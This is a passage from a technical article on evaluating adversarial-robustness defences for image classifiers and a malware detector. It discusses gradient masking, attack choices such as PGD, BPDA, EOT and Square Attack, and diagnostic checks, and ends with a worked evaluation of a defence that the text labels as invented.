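SPSA and PGD gave almost the same accuracy on the adversarial interpolation and feature scattering networks, but both overestimated it by at least 28 percentage points. Ma and colleagues showed that both attacks missed adversarial examples because the loss they followed was a poor guide to them. Only the adversarial interpolation network shows the third sign of gradient masking, since it still classified 4% of images correctly when the attack had an unlimited budget.

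Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates in otherwise ordinary training. The clipped network shows none of the four signs of gradient masking that these attacks can reveal. PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM and SPSA did, larger perturbations reduced it further, and unlimited perturbations reduced it to 0%. But PGD left the network with 11.5% accuracy where AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

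Comparing total accuracies can also hide cases where a black-box attack succeeds and a gradient-based attack fails. Suppose PGD breaks 55 of 100 images and Square Attack breaks only 40, but 12 of those 40 are images that PGD had failed to break. Square Attack is weaker overall, but its results show that PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 12 images.

### A malware detector tested with weak attacks

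*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) treats the low success of black-box attacks as evidence of robustness. The paper's detector classifies Windows programs from 2,381 numerical features. It estimates its uncertainty from ten passes with random dropout, then rounds the features to 8, 6 or 4 bits, using fewer bits when it is less certain. It also uses a second classifier for uncertain files. The table shows how often each attack got past the defended detector.

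| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 37.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 35.2% |
| BPDA with EOT, up to 50 steps | 31.5% |
| FGSM | 31.2% |
| Square Attack, up to 5,000 queries | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump, up to 3,000 queries | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that such consistent results indicate genuine robustness rather than gradient masking. But the black-box attacks may have failed for other reasons. Dropout makes scores and labels vary between queries, which hinders both attacks, and rounding hides small changes. Square Attack also relies on patches of neighbouring pixels, which a list of file features doesn't have. The evaluation doesn't report success rates for these two attacks on the undefended detector, so readers can't tell how well they work on this kind of data.

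The result for BPDA with EOT is more worrying. This attack was meant to handle both the rounding and the dropout, yet it did worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which isn't designed to handle either. BPDA often needs extra steps, so 50 may have been too few. The tests neither prove nor rule out that the detector masks its gradients.

### A defence that passes all five checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence doesn't rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, answered with a counterexample, parametric noise injection (PNI). PNI adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers:

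$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i \eta.$$

Here $v_i$ is the original value, η is normally distributed noise, and the network learns the scale $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. The scale can be shared across a whole layer or a channel (one group of values within a layer), or learned separately for each value.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at ε = 4/255 with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. The last column shows accuracy when PGD averaged 25 gradients per step.

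| Noise | Clean images | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| Weights, one scale per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one scale per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one scale per value | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Outputs, one scale per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Outputs, one scale per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

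Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add between 4 and 12 points of robust accuracy. With averaged gradients, every noisy network had robust accuracy 3 to 8 points lower than the network without noise. The noisy networks still had some real robustness, presumably from adversarial training.

The five checks can miss this because the gradients are noisy but still somewhat useful. More steps average out some of the noise, so PGD still beats FGSM, and larger perturbation budgets still help. The noise also interferes with black-box attacks, so they are less likely to beat gradient-based ones.

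Popovic and colleagues rely on the evaluation by PNI's designers for the claim that PNI passes the checks. They did not repeat the checks on their own networks, so the counterexample combines evidence from two sets of experiments. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but they don't claim that the longer list would catch every case.

### Planting adversarial examples

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). It changes the model so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then measures how many of them the attack finds. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

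1. Keep the defence and all the network's layers except the last.
2. Choose another point within the perturbation budget.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the original image belongs to one class and the chosen point to the other.
4. Check that random sampling doesn't easily find the second class.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified model.

If the attack fails, it has missed an adversarial example that the evaluator knows exists. The new labels have no meaning, so the failure can't indicate robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues reported that the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

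The 60% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere comes from this test. It shows that the attack was too weak to support the claimed accuracy. It can't be used to estimate how far off that accuracy was, because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than the natural ones.

An attack needs a high pass rate to be trustworthy, but a high pass rate isn't sufficient, because replacing the last layer may remove the cause of the masking. This can happen, for example, when very large logits saturate the softmax output.

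### Watching the attack run

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), by Maura Pintor and colleagues, examines what happens during an attack on each image and links six observations to likely remedies.

| Observation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | Use a smooth stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| The loss changes erratically between nearby points or repeated runs | Average the gradient (EOT) |
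| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that the model classifies correctly | Keep the best image found on the way |
| The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The perturbation fools the model used to compute it but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

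These observations give an evaluator something to fix, whereas a black-box attack outperforming a gradient-based one shows only that a better attack exists. But an attack can also converge smoothly to the wrong point, as in Ma and colleagues' example with a single input, where more steps or averaging would not have helped.

AutoAttack runs some related checks automatically. It warns if the model seems to return probabilities instead of logits, if some gradients are exactly zero, if repeated predictions differ, or if the model appears to run an optimisation while classifying. It also warns if Square Attack succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed. The last warning would apply to Boytsov and colleagues' single classifier with a front end.

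The warnings don't correct the reported accuracy, and switching to the version of AutoAttack recommended for random models may not be enough, as Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble showed. A model that triggers a warning therefore needs to be tested with a new attack. The original attack may be inadequate even if no warning appears.

### Plotting the loss

A plot of the loss can suggest why an attack fails. The evaluator chooses two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the space of images and computes

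$$L(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2)$$

over a grid of values for α and β. Zhang and colleagues pointed $d_1$ towards a known adversarial example and chose $d_2$ at random, perpendicular to it. A grid of 41 by 41 points takes 1,681 forward passes, or 50 times as many if the evaluator averages 50 random draws at each point.

For Ensemble everything everywhere, fixing the random choices made the plot much smoother, so randomness was a major cause of the roughness. Averaging the loss over many draws also gave a surface that was more stable on a large scale but still had small spikes. This suggested that an attack should average its gradients, though it would still need many steps.

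*Measuring the False Sense of Security* used a simpler plot of the loss along the gradient from each image. On undefended networks, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. On robust networks it rose much less, and on networks with masked gradients it rose sharply and soon fell again.

Such a plot covers only one or two directions out of 3,072. A smooth surface can still lead an attack to the wrong class or to a poor local maximum, so plots are better for finding the cause of a failure than for ruling out failure.

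### Numerical scores for masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* also tried to quantify masking. Its two most successful scores were the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations and the agreement in direction between consecutive PGD iterations. Both take little compute, and low values are meant to indicate masking.

| Networks | FGSM–PGD similarity | Agreement between iterations |
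|---|---|---|
| Undefended (3) | 0.06 to 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Defended, judged to mask gradients (6) | 0.07 to 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| Defended, judged not to (16) | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.43 to 0.68 |

The scores separate the two groups of defended networks. But although PGD reduces the accuracy of undefended networks to 0%, these networks score as low as masked ones. The scores therefore seem to measure the curvature of the loss, which affects one-step attacks far more than PGD. A low score is a reason to investigate but can't establish masking by itself.

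The labels behind this comparison are also uncertain. They are based on the familiar warning signs and on a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks. One undefended ResNet-18 had such a gap, with 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack. The paper judges its scores partly by how well they match the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy, which is close to what the first score already measures. All 25 networks were ResNets or WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the paper advises comparing a network's scores only with those of a robust network of the same design.

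### Automated tools from 2026

Talluri's AUTO-ART screens a model before running expensive attacks. One of its signals is the average length of the loss gradient,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\|\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i)\right\|_2,$$

which counts as suspicious above 0.1. The other two are a gap between white-box and black-box results and a gradient that changes too much when noise is added. AUTO-ART reports masking when at least two of the three signals exceed their limits.

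Talluri reports detecting 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients (92%). The paper doesn't name the configurations, and Talluri used the same 12 to choose the gradient threshold. With so few cases, the reported 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how much to trust a positive result.

The gradient signal also misses an important kind of masking, because a saturated classifier whose gradients are all zero, like some of the ballot classifiers, would get the best possible value. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the adversarial interpolation network had an average gradient length of 0.022, shorter than that of three networks trained with Jacobian regularisation (which penalises sensitivity to the input) that showed no masking. Any upper limit on gradient length that flagged the interpolation network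 would therefore also flag those three.

The gradient signal flagged two of ten leaderboard models. One was the network from *Fast is better than free*, but *Measuring the False Sense of Security* had found no signs of masking in that network. Talluri notes that both flagged models had lower robust accuracy, but low robustness is not evidence of masking.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called structural gradient alignment (SGA), which compares the edges in an image with the edges in a map of the model's gradient. It needs only one gradient for each of a few unlabelled images (ten in the main tests). Across 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, SGA and PGD-based rankings put two models from the same group in the same order about 84% of the time.

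Agreement with PGD shows that SGA can predict attack results, but not that it can detect masking. If PGD overstates a model's robustness, SGA can agree with it and also be wrong. One vision-language model ranked first under PGD but usually fifth under SGA, and only a stronger attack could show which ranking was more accurate. Another reason for caution is that an attack produced cat-like features on Ensemble everything everywhere even though its robustness is low. Wang and colleagues present SGA as a first stage before thorough attacks.

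### A worked evaluation of an invented defence

The following defence and its results are invented. It adds random noise to a CIFAR-10 image, rounds each colour value to four bits, and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claim 61.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under 20 steps of PGD. They used BPDA for the rounding but drew only one noise sample per step.

The evaluator first reproduces the claim on 1,000 images. A separate script loads the saved adversarial images, confirms that no colour value has changed by more than 8, and classifies them with the original defence. This check guards against errors like the one that inflated the budget in Zhang and colleagues' first attack.

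The next tests check for the five warning signs of gradient masking. FGSM leaves 67.2% accuracy, so it is weaker than PGD. Doubling the perturbation budget lowers accuracy under PGD to 41.0%, and an unlimited budget lowers it to 0%. Random sampling finds no adversarial examples for 50 images that survived PGD. Square Attack is also weaker than PGD overall, leaving 69.4% accuracy, but it breaks 31 images that PGD missed, so accuracy under attack is at most 57.9%.

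The evaluator then looks for the cause. Two gradients computed at the same image with different noise have an average cosine similarity of 0.15, and the loss is still rising at step 20. A plot of the loss is jagged with one noise draw and much smoother when averaged over 50. In the test with planted adversarial examples, the designers' attack finds 58% of them. PGD with 50 draws per step and 200 steps finds 96%, so the evaluator uses these settings for the real attack.

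Finally, the evaluator designs an adaptive attack. One version computes adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that has the same weights but no noise or rounding, then uses them as starting points for PGD on the full defence. Another targets each wrong class in turn. The last column combines each attack with all those above it by keeping the worst result for each image.

| Attack | Accuracy under this attack | Worst result per image so far |
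|---|---|---|
| Designers' PGD | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Square Attack | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| PGD, 50 draws and 200 steps | 44.8% | 44.1% |
| Same, starting from the copy's adversarial examples | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| Same, targeting each wrong class | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Square Attack, averaging 20 responses | 58.5% | 39.1% |

If $c_i(a)$ is 1 when the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, the last column is

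$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_i(a).$$

To avoid counting chance errors as successful attacks, the evaluator decides each $c_i(a)$ by a majority of 101 predictions with fresh noise.

The final black-box attack breaks only one image that the others missed, so there is little sign of remaining masking that this attack can exploit. The evaluator reports 39.1% as the new upper bound on robust accuracy. Without the noise and rounding, the adversarially trained classifier has 40.5% robust accuracy under those of the same attacks that apply to it, so the added components gave no measurable benefit.
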